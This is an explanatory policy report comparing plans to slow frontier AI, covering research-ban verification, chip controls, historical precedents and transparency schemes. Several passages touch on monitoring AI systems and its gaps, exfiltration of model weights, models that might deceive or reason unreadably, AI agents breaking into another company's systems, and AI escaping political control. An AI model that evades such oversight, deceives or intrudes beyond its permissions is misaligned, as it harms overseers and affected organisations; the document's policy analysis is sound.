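The figure of 5,000 is rough. Six developers had named 2,708 contributors in their reports and announcements, and the team added an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. The leading companies have grown since then, and some people who have left them could still do the work. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the total number of relevant people. A government could keep track of that many. It would need about 230 full-time interviewers to interview 50,000 people for one day each per year.

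Counting people will become less useful as AI systems take over research. A secret project now needs both experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the experts' work, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and the copy is much harder to find than a team of researchers. However, people have fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to closely monitoring scientists.

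### What MIRI's draft agreement would restrict

MIRI's draft agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than people at every cognitive task. It restricts research that would materially advance towards that goal or make the agreement harder to verify. Four kinds are on the list:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
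- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities. The list of restricted research could grow to include approaches other than today's machine learning. Scher and colleagues worry about these approaches because they might need so little compute that chip controls would hardly affect them.

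An international body would divide restricted research into *controlled* research, which could continue under monitoring, and *banned* research, which would be illegal. The body could move the boundary as the field changed. Governments would have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research, or supplying chips for it. The ban would cover all these activities because a company in one country might employ a researcher in a second who runs experiments on chips in a third.

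Each government would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules and punishes violations. Researchers who accidentally made a banned discovery could report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and monitor where people with relevant experience work. A researcher's own government could send someone to the interview. Scher and colleagues point to a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, which suggests that governments could offer researchers money as well as threaten them with prison.

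The draft relies heavily on insiders to report violations. It would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void contracts that forbade them to report, and offer them and their families asylum. If credible information pointed to a particular site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But these inspections would need consensus on the agreement's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block inspections of its own territory, where the other would most want to look.

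Inspectors would also check the training runs that the agreement permits. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only approved methods. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would have evidence that someone had done banned research, even if they never found where. This is one of the draft's better ideas because large clusters are easier to watch than people's notebooks. This check wouldn't apply to smaller runs, which need no approval.

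### What each monitoring method could detect

Scher's 2026 paper starts from this draft and examines how governments could check that nobody was doing banned research, but does not settle which research to ban. It considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects with good security, established companies that mostly obey the law, and academics or other small groups acting on their own. It lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks those in each group by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

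Eight of them concern secret projects, listed here from most to least promising:

| Mechanism | What it could detect | Readiness and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | A secret project, through someone who knows about it | Ready; a similar US programme for financial crime has paid out over $2 billion since 2010 |
| Intelligence on known high-risk people and organisations | Suspicious hiring, chip rentals or communications | Ready |
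| Intelligence searches for unknown projects | Projects that nobody had suspected | Harder than for weapons programmes, because research needs few chips |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Banned work done since the agreement began | Ready; chemical weapons inspectors have this right |
| International warrants and inspections | Notes, files and code | Need a trusted judge or similar authority |
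| Public orders from leaders to obey and report | Nothing directly, but they encourage reporting | Ready |
| Lie detection | Possible deception in interviews | Unreliable |
| Sting operations | People willing to join a secret project or supply it with chips | Police already use them for other crimes |

Whistleblowing works best against projects that involve many people. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 100 people would have an 87% chance of being reported within the year, but one with 10 people would have only an 18% chance. A project that left most of the work to AI systems would have few people who could report it.

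If few researchers break the rules, lie detection can flag many more innocent people than violators. For example, if 50 out of 50,000 researchers had broken the rules, a test that flagged 90% of violators and 5% of everyone else would identify 45 violators and about 2,500 innocent people. Scher proposes using such tests only as a reason to investigate further, but investigators would still spend most of their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

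Another twelve mechanisms apply to organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors, such as today's leading laboratories:

| Mechanism | What it could detect | Readiness and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review by AI | New training methods in code, experiment logs and documents | Similar tools exist; inspectors must know that the AI is reliable and sees all the code |
| Resident auditors | Daily work that breaks the rules | Ready; US nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
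| Monitoring software on work devices | Banned work on those devices | Common in companies, but outside oversight would be new |
| Checks on chip design software | Banned chip designs | Need help from a few software companies |
| Checks at chip factories | Chips whose performance has improved | Few factories make advanced chips |
| Signed statements from several employees | Violations that a signatory refuses to hide | Cheap, but weak against a determined violator |
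| Advance registration of research plans | Projects likely to cross the line | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Review before publication | Banned results in papers | Precedents in nuclear research and patents |
| Training for researchers | Nothing directly, but it prevents accidental violations | Ready |
| Records that inspectors can request | Gaps between an organisation's records and its products | Easier than resident auditors, but weaker |
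| Tests of AI models | Improvements that declared work can't explain | Need access to the model; results are hard to interpret |
| Controlled workplaces | Little directly, but they make other monitoring harder to avoid | Intrusive |

These measures would probably work on established companies, which have thousands of employees and a lot to lose. They would also be expensive and unpleasant for the researchers. Scher prefers automated review because software could check the code and report only violations to human inspectors, which would protect trade secrets.

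Five more mechanisms monitor the chips themselves:

| Mechanism | What it could detect | Readiness and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training runs | Unapproved methods in the training code | Can't see methods used only on undeclared chips |
| Monitoring of inference | AI systems doing banned research | Many companies already screen for other misuse, but proving full coverage to outsiders is hard |
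| Review of training data | Banned improvements in data | Needs more research |
| Monitoring of general chip activity | Patterns that resemble banned experiments | Works best if the ban is simple, such as no new training |
| Limiting chips to approved models | Little directly, but it prevents chips from running models that can do research | Tests can't reliably show that a model lacks this ability |

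All five depend on the chip inventory, so a government couldn't rely on them unless it had found most of the chips. Controlling research therefore depends partly on controlling chips, even for a government that cares only about research.

The last three mechanisms are meant to keep dangerous tools away from potential violators. Governments could prevent companies from developing AI systems that can automate research, keep such systems from spreading, and secure the algorithms and data that leading laboratories already have. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data to prevent the development of systems that can automate research. But because AI agents already do part of the research, a new agreement would have to rely more on security and on limiting which models may run on chips.

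Scher is unsure how easy verification would be. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could run both experiments and AI systems that do research. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence gathering for detecting covert projects. He prefers automated review of code and inference for declared organisations, along with the check for new methods in training runs.

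A ban could also work without catching every violator, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that work on frontier methods would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If it fell to 10% and the efficiency of methods had been tripling every year, the next tripling would take ten years, assuming the pace of research is proportional to effort. It would take a little over three years if the pace follows the square root of effort, as in the rule for compute.

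Either result would be a large slowdown over a year or two. But over twenty years, efficiency would rise ninefold in the proportional case and about a thousandfold in the square-root case. A lasting halt would therefore need much better monitoring than a short delay, or much greater certainty about how few people would continue the research.

### Secrecy in nuclear physics

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history by Weart, describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Under his plan, journals would record the date of each paper but delay printing it, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

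Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed to delay publication. But a French team under Frédéric Joliot had already reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and it refused to delay its next paper. Its members doubted that everyone would comply and feared losing credit and funding to rivals. They had also read a mistaken news release suggesting that the secret was already out. The plan collapsed within weeks, and the French paper helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

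A second attempt to restrict publication of fission research succeeded in June 1940. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, without any law or government involvement. By then Germany was defeating France, and scientists who had opposed secrecy changed their minds. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal.

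Even this late secrecy may have mattered. Earlier that year, Enrico Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the result secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of.

The government then took over, classifying work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, under a presidential order of 1940, according to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. Under the Act, information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone created it, a principle known as "born secret". The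 Department of Energy still runs this system under the successor act of 1954, so the legal restriction has lasted 80 years.

The law couldn't make people forget what scientists had already published. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes young physicists in Pennsylvania who gave seminars after the war on how reactors and bombs work. None was an expert. They used pre-war papers and a technical history that the US government released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

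This precedent offers only limited encouragement for a ban on AI research. Breit had to persuade a small community facing a common enemy, while thousands of AI researchers work for competing companies and can publish online without asking an editor. Secrecy was also only one barrier to a bomb, since a country that knew the physics still needed uranium or plutonium and large plants to produce it. The equivalent barrier in AI is chips, and tens of millions of them are already running.

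### Controls on cryptography

The US government also tried to restrict encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. It classed encryption software as a military item, so exporting it required a licence. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also let the government forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions. Scher and colleagues report hundreds of these secrecy orders for cryptography patents over the decades.

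The export rules affected ordinary academic work because foreigners can read journals and attend lectures. Daniel Bernstein, who had developed the encryption method Snuffle as an academic project, sued the government, arguing that he couldn't freely teach it, present it at conferences or publish it. A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The Supreme Court never considered the case, so the law on software as speech remains unsettled.

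The strict export controls ended in the same year, according to Scher and colleagues. By then, people outside government knew how to write strong encryption software and had good commercial reasons to use it. The same is now true of AI, and a government can't recall either kind of software after release.

But the controls on encryption mainly limited what people could share abroad, so they didn't test whether a state can stop research. Encryption also runs on any computer, whereas a new method for training frontier models is of limited use without a large cluster. A government that controls the clusters therefore has a second chance to stop the method from being used.

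### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared the results might be dangerous and hard to contain. The voluntary pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with guidelines. These still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes.

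The pause was short, covered a narrow set of experiments and had the support of the people who would otherwise have done them. Nobody had to search for secret laboratories, so the pause is little evidence of whether a government could enforce a ban against researchers who opposed it.

The commercial stakes are also very different from those at Asilomar. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for customers while preparing to sell shares to the public. The biologists also wanted to resume their experiments safely, whereas a long ban on frontier AI research would end many people's careers. Asilomar is a better model for a brief pause that a few laboratories agree to, with a clear end, than for the restrictions in MIRI's draft.

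### The secrecy that companies already practise

AI companies now keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in a January 2026 interview that commercial pressure prevents companies from sharing some research as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Albergotti counts the decline in open research among the things slowing AI, along with shortages of memory chips, and Hassabis said it might be good that progress was not as fast.

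Hassabis didn't estimate the size of the effect, and people at leading laboratories have told Albergotti that there is no effect, because researchers change companies so often that the laboratories might as well publish. Both accounts could be partly right, since secrecy may hold back academics and small companies more than rivals who can hire each other's staff. The quick spread of reasoning models after o1 also suggests that a secret method gives its owner a lead of months.

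A government could strengthen this secrecy fairly easily by requiring laboratories to protect their methods better. That would slow followers, including any secret project, but the leading laboratories could continue their research. Outsiders would also know less about what those laboratories had discovered, so some people would rather make research more transparent.

### Free speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face a serious constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment's protection of speech to cover AI research and probably the algorithms used in training, since people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't cover a model's parameters, which only a machine can use.

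Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

Only one court has directly addressed the "born secret" rule. In 1979, a district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The judge could rely on decades of evidence of what such bombs do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems, but that falls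 far short of irreparable harm to the nation.

The best reply to the free-speech objection is to regulate experiments instead of publications. Courts have often upheld rules on what software does, even when they accepted that code can be speech, and the government has to meet a lower standard for such rules. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could survive in court if it had clear criteria, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. A similar system for large experiments would have a better chance than a ban on papers. MIRI's draft goes much further and would prohibit teaching or publishing banned methods, which would be the hardest part to defend.

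American courts could also accept some restrictions before a disaster occurs. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would apply more easily to AI that helps people make biological weapons than to loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

### Safety research and the boundary of a ban

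Restrictions could also stop research that makes AI safer, because safety research, such as work on getting a model to follow instructions, may also make the model more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and helped make ChatGPT useful. Scher acknowledges that badly designed restrictions could damage research that ought to be legal, and that governments could misuse the monitoring for surveillance or political repression.

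The controlled category is meant to solve this problem. Safety researchers could register their plans, work under monitoring and submit their results for review. They could also continue to study existing models, which requires no new training method. Protecting this work is important because MIRI's draft suggests lifting the restrictions only after years of successful research on alignment, or how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. But reviewers who fear approving something dangerous may reject too much research, and the draft's explicit exemption covers specific applications, not safety research on general-purpose models.

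People also disagree about whether anyone could define the banned research clearly enough. A rule against work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence requires someone to predict the consequences of an idea before anyone has tested it. Better data filtering, faster software for chips and cheaper inference have ordinary commercial uses, but they also free up compute or make models more capable.

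Scher and colleagues reply that nuclear regulators make such decisions every day, and that an expert body could answer researchers' questions and revise the rules as it learned. Such a body would help with individual cases, but nuclear regulators deal with a much narrower subject. A simple ban on all new training above a small size would be easier to monitor, because inspectors would only have to distinguish training from inference, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work. A narrower ban would allow more of that work, but inspectors would have to understand the content of each experiment to know whether it was legal.

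## Slowdown proposals compared

The five detailed plans for slowing AI progress compared here differ on whether to restrict chips, research or both. They range from a near-total halt to a set of preparations that would restrict nothing at first. Each relies on an assumption about how heavily research depends on chips, so the evidence on that question supports some plans better than others.

### Restricting both chips and research

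MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the strictest of the five. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, move existing chips into monitored facilities and prohibit research that advances general-purpose AI. People could still use existing models, build systems for specific tasks such as driving, and train small models without approval. The ban's threshold is low enough to have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

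Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but could still be too short to solve alignment, and they don't trust AI systems to solve it faster. They also think the halt must cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up in a couple of years if China stopped too.

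They give three reasons for restricting research as well as chips:

- Steady efficiency gains would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to monitor, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.
- A sudden breakthrough could have the same effect with little warning.
- Researchers might succeed with something other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and the alternative might need far less compute.

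The draft's own thresholds give a way to test the argument about steady gains. They are a factor of 100 apart, so once methods are 100 times as efficient, a run too small to need approval could match what a run at the banned level achieves today. How soon that happens depends on which of the earlier estimates is right:

| Assumption about methods | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until methods are 100 times as efficient |
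|---|---|---|
| Scher's median rate for catch-up progress | 16× | 1.7 years |
| Historical rate for pretraining | 3× | 4 years |
| Rate in small training runs | 1.6× | 10 years |
| Historical rate, with a research ban that leaves 10% of the effort (square-root rule) | 1.4× | 13 years |
| The same ban, if progress is proportional to effort | 1.1× | 42 years |

Without restrictions on research, the thresholds would probably fail within about ten years, so a halt lasting decades seems to need those restrictions. But the first two rows probably make the thresholds look weaker than they would be under the draft's chip limits, because those rows come from years when research compute was growing quickly, and the limits would end that growth.

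The other two reasons are harder to test. The transformer shows that one invention can bring as much progress as two ordinary years, but its advantage was modest in small runs, which are the only kind the draft would leave unmonitored. Nobody has useful data on methods outside deep learning. If one of them worked on a few ordinary computers, chip controls wouldn't stop it, and a research ban would be the only protection the draft offers.

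Scher and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their draft agreement. It works best if governments adopt it before AI systems can do much of the research, because controlling how people use finished models is more intrusive than controlling training. It also leaves the chips in existence, so a country that abandoned the agreement could quickly resume AI development. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had scrapped the chips and the factories.

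### Letting compute grow and holding back methods

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes almost the opposite approach. Published in July 2026, it recommends a future called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team's earlier forecast *AI 2027*, and Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated how much a fivefold cut in compute would slow research.

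In the scenario, the two countries take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. Large-scale research stops for about six months in 2029. Companies then train larger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. The AI 2040 team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the scenario.

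The number of chips keeps growing throughout the scenario, while regulators try to slow improvements in methods. The AI Futures Project reasons that governments can destroy chips if the agreement collapses, but cannot take back a method once it is known. A secret project could also use leaked methods immediately, whereas it would struggle to get more chips. Regulators therefore steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as very large collections of training tasks.

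The team estimates that a secret Chinese project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need until about 2044 to build superintelligence. The project would take more than ten years to do what the leaders could have done in about one because it would have so few chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. The project would have 1/200 of that research compute, so under the square-root rule it would work about 14 times more slowly. That is close to the team's estimate, although leaked methods would speed the project up and failing chips would slow it down.

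Holding back methods could not by itself produce a ten-year delay. In the earlier example, compute provided between 59% and about 80% of the growth in effective compute, depending on how much methods rely on scale. If research stopped but compute kept growing, a year's progress would take 15 to 20 months. Nearly all of the delay in Plan A must therefore come from the ceiling on capability, which the governments can enforce only because they control the chips.

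Plan A avoids a longer delay mainly because the agreement might collapse, according to Astral Codex Ten. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and a nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer delay would also give a secret project more time to succeed, and better chips and methods would eventually put dangerous training within reach of a university. MIRI would address this last problem by restricting research for as long as necessary, while Plan A tries to finish before it becomes serious.

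### Making research public

Plan A's most unusual feature is total research transparency. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo named it as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Companies would have to publish almost everything their researchers can see, including code, experiments and training methods, but would keep model parameters and some training data secret.

Under the team's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, governments would separate data centres that serve users from those that do research. The serving centres could run only approved models. The research centres would log all activity, and anyone could buy computing time there, run experiments on unfinished models or ask an AI system to search the logs. To stop thieves from copying a model's parameters, the centres would send out only about one megabyte of data per second and publish a copy of everything they sent.

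The speed limit alone gives less protection than it seems to. A thief with the whole connection could copy out a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, in 18 days, though future models may be much larger and would take longer. The main protection would come from other people seeing the traffic, provided they recognised disguised parameters.

The team compared this system with two more secretive ones and a shutdown:

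| System | How it works | Share of new methods that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Almost all research is public | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors work inside a secure site but can go home; the public gets edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors can't leave the site or send information out | 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research | Nothing new to leak |

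The percentages are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. If they are roughly right, secrecy achieves little unless it is extreme, because researchers who go home at night can remember a method. Even total transparency would not leak everything, because some progress comes from huge datasets, which are much harder to copy than an idea.

The team prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials must now rely mostly on experts at the company that built a model to judge whether it is safe. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check the company's claims, and more people could work on alignment. Outsiders could also look for hidden loyalties that a company or government had trained into a model.

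Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an author who works at METR, describes how limited outside access is now. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies a list of questions and justify each one in advance, rather than ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors. Companies could remove information from the published report, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the answers.

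The same author doubts that governments will adopt total transparency, because they would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give away very valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects a weaker system based on outside auditors. The AI 2040 team adds that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for bad behaviour, if they had to publish the results.

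### Would transparency slow research?

AI 2040 argues that companies would invest less in new methods if competitors could copy them immediately. Its example is models that reason in strings of numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers think this would make models harder to supervise, but a company may work on it anyway because a rival might do so first. With total transparency, each company could see that its rivals weren't working on it, and no company that succeeded could keep the advantage.

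Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the first company to use a method might still profit from being early, and that companies might shift their spending to research that works only with their own data or hardware. They also argued that openness could attract talented people to the field, since many scientists like to publish.

A reader reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found the last objection compelling when an interviewer put it to him. Dean said that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation. This concession is important because, although transparency may help regulators see what companies are doing, Plan A still needs someone to decide which methods to ban.

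### The argument over limits on publishing

One critic thinks Plan A's approach to research is the opposite of what is needed. If researchers can publish freely, the critic argues, someone will probably discover a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The critic would allow only people with security clearances to learn advanced methods and would make it a serious crime to share them. American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories.

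The critic's main evidence is that AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries freely. For example, Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Restrictions on military radar research show that governments can limit for a long time what experts publish.

Kokotajlo's team replied that Plan A does try to slow the discovery of new methods, and that stricter limits would have drawbacks as well as benefits. Restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether companies' safety claims are sound. The team was open to stricter limits if governments had the will to impose them and could reduce the drawbacks. It also said that Plan S, a long shutdown described in the same scenario, might be better than Plan A.

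This reply assumes that companies will keep building new models, which will give the public claims to judge. The critic would rather ban new models, and values public understanding mainly because it might lead people to demand a ban. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether development can continue safely, and only part of it is about publishing.

Another participant asked what would happen if researchers found a very efficient algorithm under the critic's system. Both governments would know about it, and each could use it secretly. The critic agreed that this would be very bad and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. On this view, secrecy would delay the discovery and keep it from the public without making it safe.

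The evidence on scale gives Plan A some support here. One participant pointed out that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found for pretraining. If future discoveries are similar, publishing them would help large, monitored clusters much more than small, hidden ones. But the critic worries about a discovery unlike past ones, and the experiments can't show how likely that is. If someone made such a discovery, total transparency would spread it faster than any alternative.

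A further objection is that new methods could make existing open-weight models more dangerous, and governments can't withdraw those models. Transparency is also hard to reverse, because rivals keep what they have learned even if a government stops further publication. Both points favour starting with audits and opening up more later if they prove inadequate.

### Who would decide which methods to ban

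For dangerous research, Plan A has the two countries discuss anything one of them dislikes "and perhaps agree to ban it". Some readers thought this left out the most difficult part, which is deciding who would judge an unfamiliar method, how quickly, and what would happen if governments disagreed.

One critic described how such a decision might go. An Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, and that the paper leaves out important details. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and about an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be more likely to deceive people. The American president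 then has to persuade other leaders to give up a method their companies already use.

The critic expects this kind of regulation to slow progress by at most a factor of two, mainly through bureaucracy, and to reward companies that break the rules. The critic is much more confident that governments can control chips and the machines that make them, because these are physical objects. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier evidence that inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge research.

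Astral Codex Ten describes the scenario's answer to this kind of problem, which is that AI systems that forecast well would help voters, journalists and politicians make better decisions by advising them. The critic had considered this and didn't believe that AI assistants would fix the dysfunction. Nobody has tested the idea on a comparable political decision, so it is a weak basis for a plan that needs regulators to act within weeks.

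Another reader found it unrealistic that the American and Chinese presidents would settle limits on capability by telephone, since international agreements normally depend on established procedures. *AI 2040* is a story about leaders who choose well, so it is useful for finding problems but of little use for predicting how ordinary officials would handle them. A standing body of experts with deadlines, and a rule that a new method stays banned until both countries approve it, would answer part of the objection. These changes would also bring Plan A closer to MIRI's draft, and Plan A would then share the draft's difficulty in defining banned research.

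Some people doubt that any procedure would withstand the AI systems Plan A permits. One commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that a million AI systems as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann "will not remain within the bounds of your political order". Plan A relies on keeping these systems in secure data centres, monitored by people and other AI systems. If that failed, a low limit on AI capability would matter more than the choice between restricting chips and restricting algorithms.

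### Restricting chips and letting research continue

A participant in the discussion of Plan A proposed a variant called Plan A\*. The participant appears to work at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong and helped to produce the scenario. Under Plan A\*, governments would keep many of Plan A's other measures but heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of building many new data centres. They would let research continue and expect the shortage of chips to slow it. The participant thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years "in many worlds".

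The proposal is only a few sentences long and includes no calculation. The growth models can show what would have to be true for the estimate to be right. Suppose compute stops growing completely when superintelligence is one or two years away at the old pace, with compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold:

| Remaining progress, at the old pace | If methods still improve threefold a year | If research slows, but AI helps | If research slows and people do all of it |
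|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.5 years | 5 years | 13 years |
| Two years | 5 years | 19 years | about 200 years |

The last two columns use the growth model in which research slows when its inputs stop growing. The column with AI help uses the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated. There, a delay of 15 to 30 years is plausible if the freeze begins about two years before superintelligence, but not if it begins one year before. If the chip shortage doesn't slow research at all, the estimate is far too high.

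Plan A\* therefore depends more than any other proposal on the finding that research needs chips. It also depends on acting early. Governments could make it more reliable by reducing the number of chips instead of only limiting new ones, or by preventing laboratories from moving chips to research. The estimates leave out gains that appear only at large scale, which would lengthen the delay, and breakthroughs, which could greatly shorten it.

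The critic who described the Indian company would go further and have governments destroy many existing chips, the chip factories and the machines that print the finest circuits. The critic thinks rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement wouldn't immediately restart the race. China's experience suggests that rebuilding would be slow. One reader noted that China has been trying to build its own version of the most advanced printing machines since about 2019 and hopes to make working chips with them by 2028. The project has taken this long even with help from former employees of the only company that makes these machines.

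The AI 2040 team thought dismantling the industry might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips is a minor threat if everyone else has hundreds of millions, but it could take the lead if everyone else has very few. The critic replied that spies would probably discover such a project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years. Epoch AI considers chip lifetimes uncertain, so the argument about chip failure is weak. The team's worry also applies to Plan A\*, but less strongly, because governments would still have many chips.

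Supporters of Plan A also argue that having more chips would let people use advanced AI for medicine and alignment research during the delay. Under Plan A\*, people would have less of this help but more years to work.

### Capping and taxing research compute

In June 2026, felipecalerof proposed that governments slow AI research by capping the total compute a company can use for research and development, and taxing use below the cap at a rate that rises with the amount. A limit on single training runs would make evasion harder. Companies could still serve customers, and their researchers could study and publish whatever they liked.

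The main target is total research compute, because a training threshold would leave about nine-tenths of it unrestricted. A ban on new data centres would be too broad, since it would restrict customer and scientific uses as much as research.

A cap suits dangers that may appear suddenly, such as a model escaping control, because the government knows exactly how much compute it has allowed. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, because it lets the most valuable research continue while making the rest too expensive. For unemployment, felipecalerof suggests a separate tax on using the most capable models.

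Governments would slow progress most during what felipecalerof calls a critical window, when AI is close enough to a danger for people to study that danger but is not yet dangerous. The delay would have no fixed length. Governments could adjust the limits as they learned more, and relax them once further preparation brought little benefit. A six-month pause before the window would only postpone it, and might make progress through it faster because of overhang.

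If a company's research compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the square-root rule implies that a cap at today's level would cut its pace of research to 45% of the uncapped pace after one year and 20% after two. A tax would be weaker. If it doubled the price of research compute and the company's budget stayed the same, compute would halve and research would slow by a factor of 1.4. A company whose budget was growing as fast as Anthropic's could make up for the tax in about five months. Felipecalerof accepts that a tax becomes less effective as companies become willing to pay more.

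The main difficulty would be enforcement, because inspectors can't easily tell research by AI agents from work for customers. A company could report some of its research as work for customers. Governments could avoid this by capping all the chips a laboratory uses, but this would also restrict the commercial services that felipecalerof wants to protect. The cap also wouldn't cover small laboratories, which is acceptable for a short slowdown at the frontier but not for a long halt.

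Felipecalerof isn't sure that slowing AI will ever be a good idea, but thinks the United States could do it without China if the American lead became large enough. Chinese companies are only about half a year behind, however, and an American cap would give them time to catch up.

### Preparing now and redirecting research later

The Institute for Progress proposes the least restrictive of the five plans. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides. They would first define thresholds for when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

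Until then, the government would mainly prepare by collecting more information about automated research, hiring more experts and supporting technology for verifying international agreements. Fist and colleagues want any measure to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They also don't want measures to slow the use of existing AI, put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that a few companies could use to gain power.

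This plan's thresholds would work only if people outside a company knew when it had crossed one. Two bills in Congress would help. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models that demonstrate, unprompted, an ability to greatly speed up AI research.

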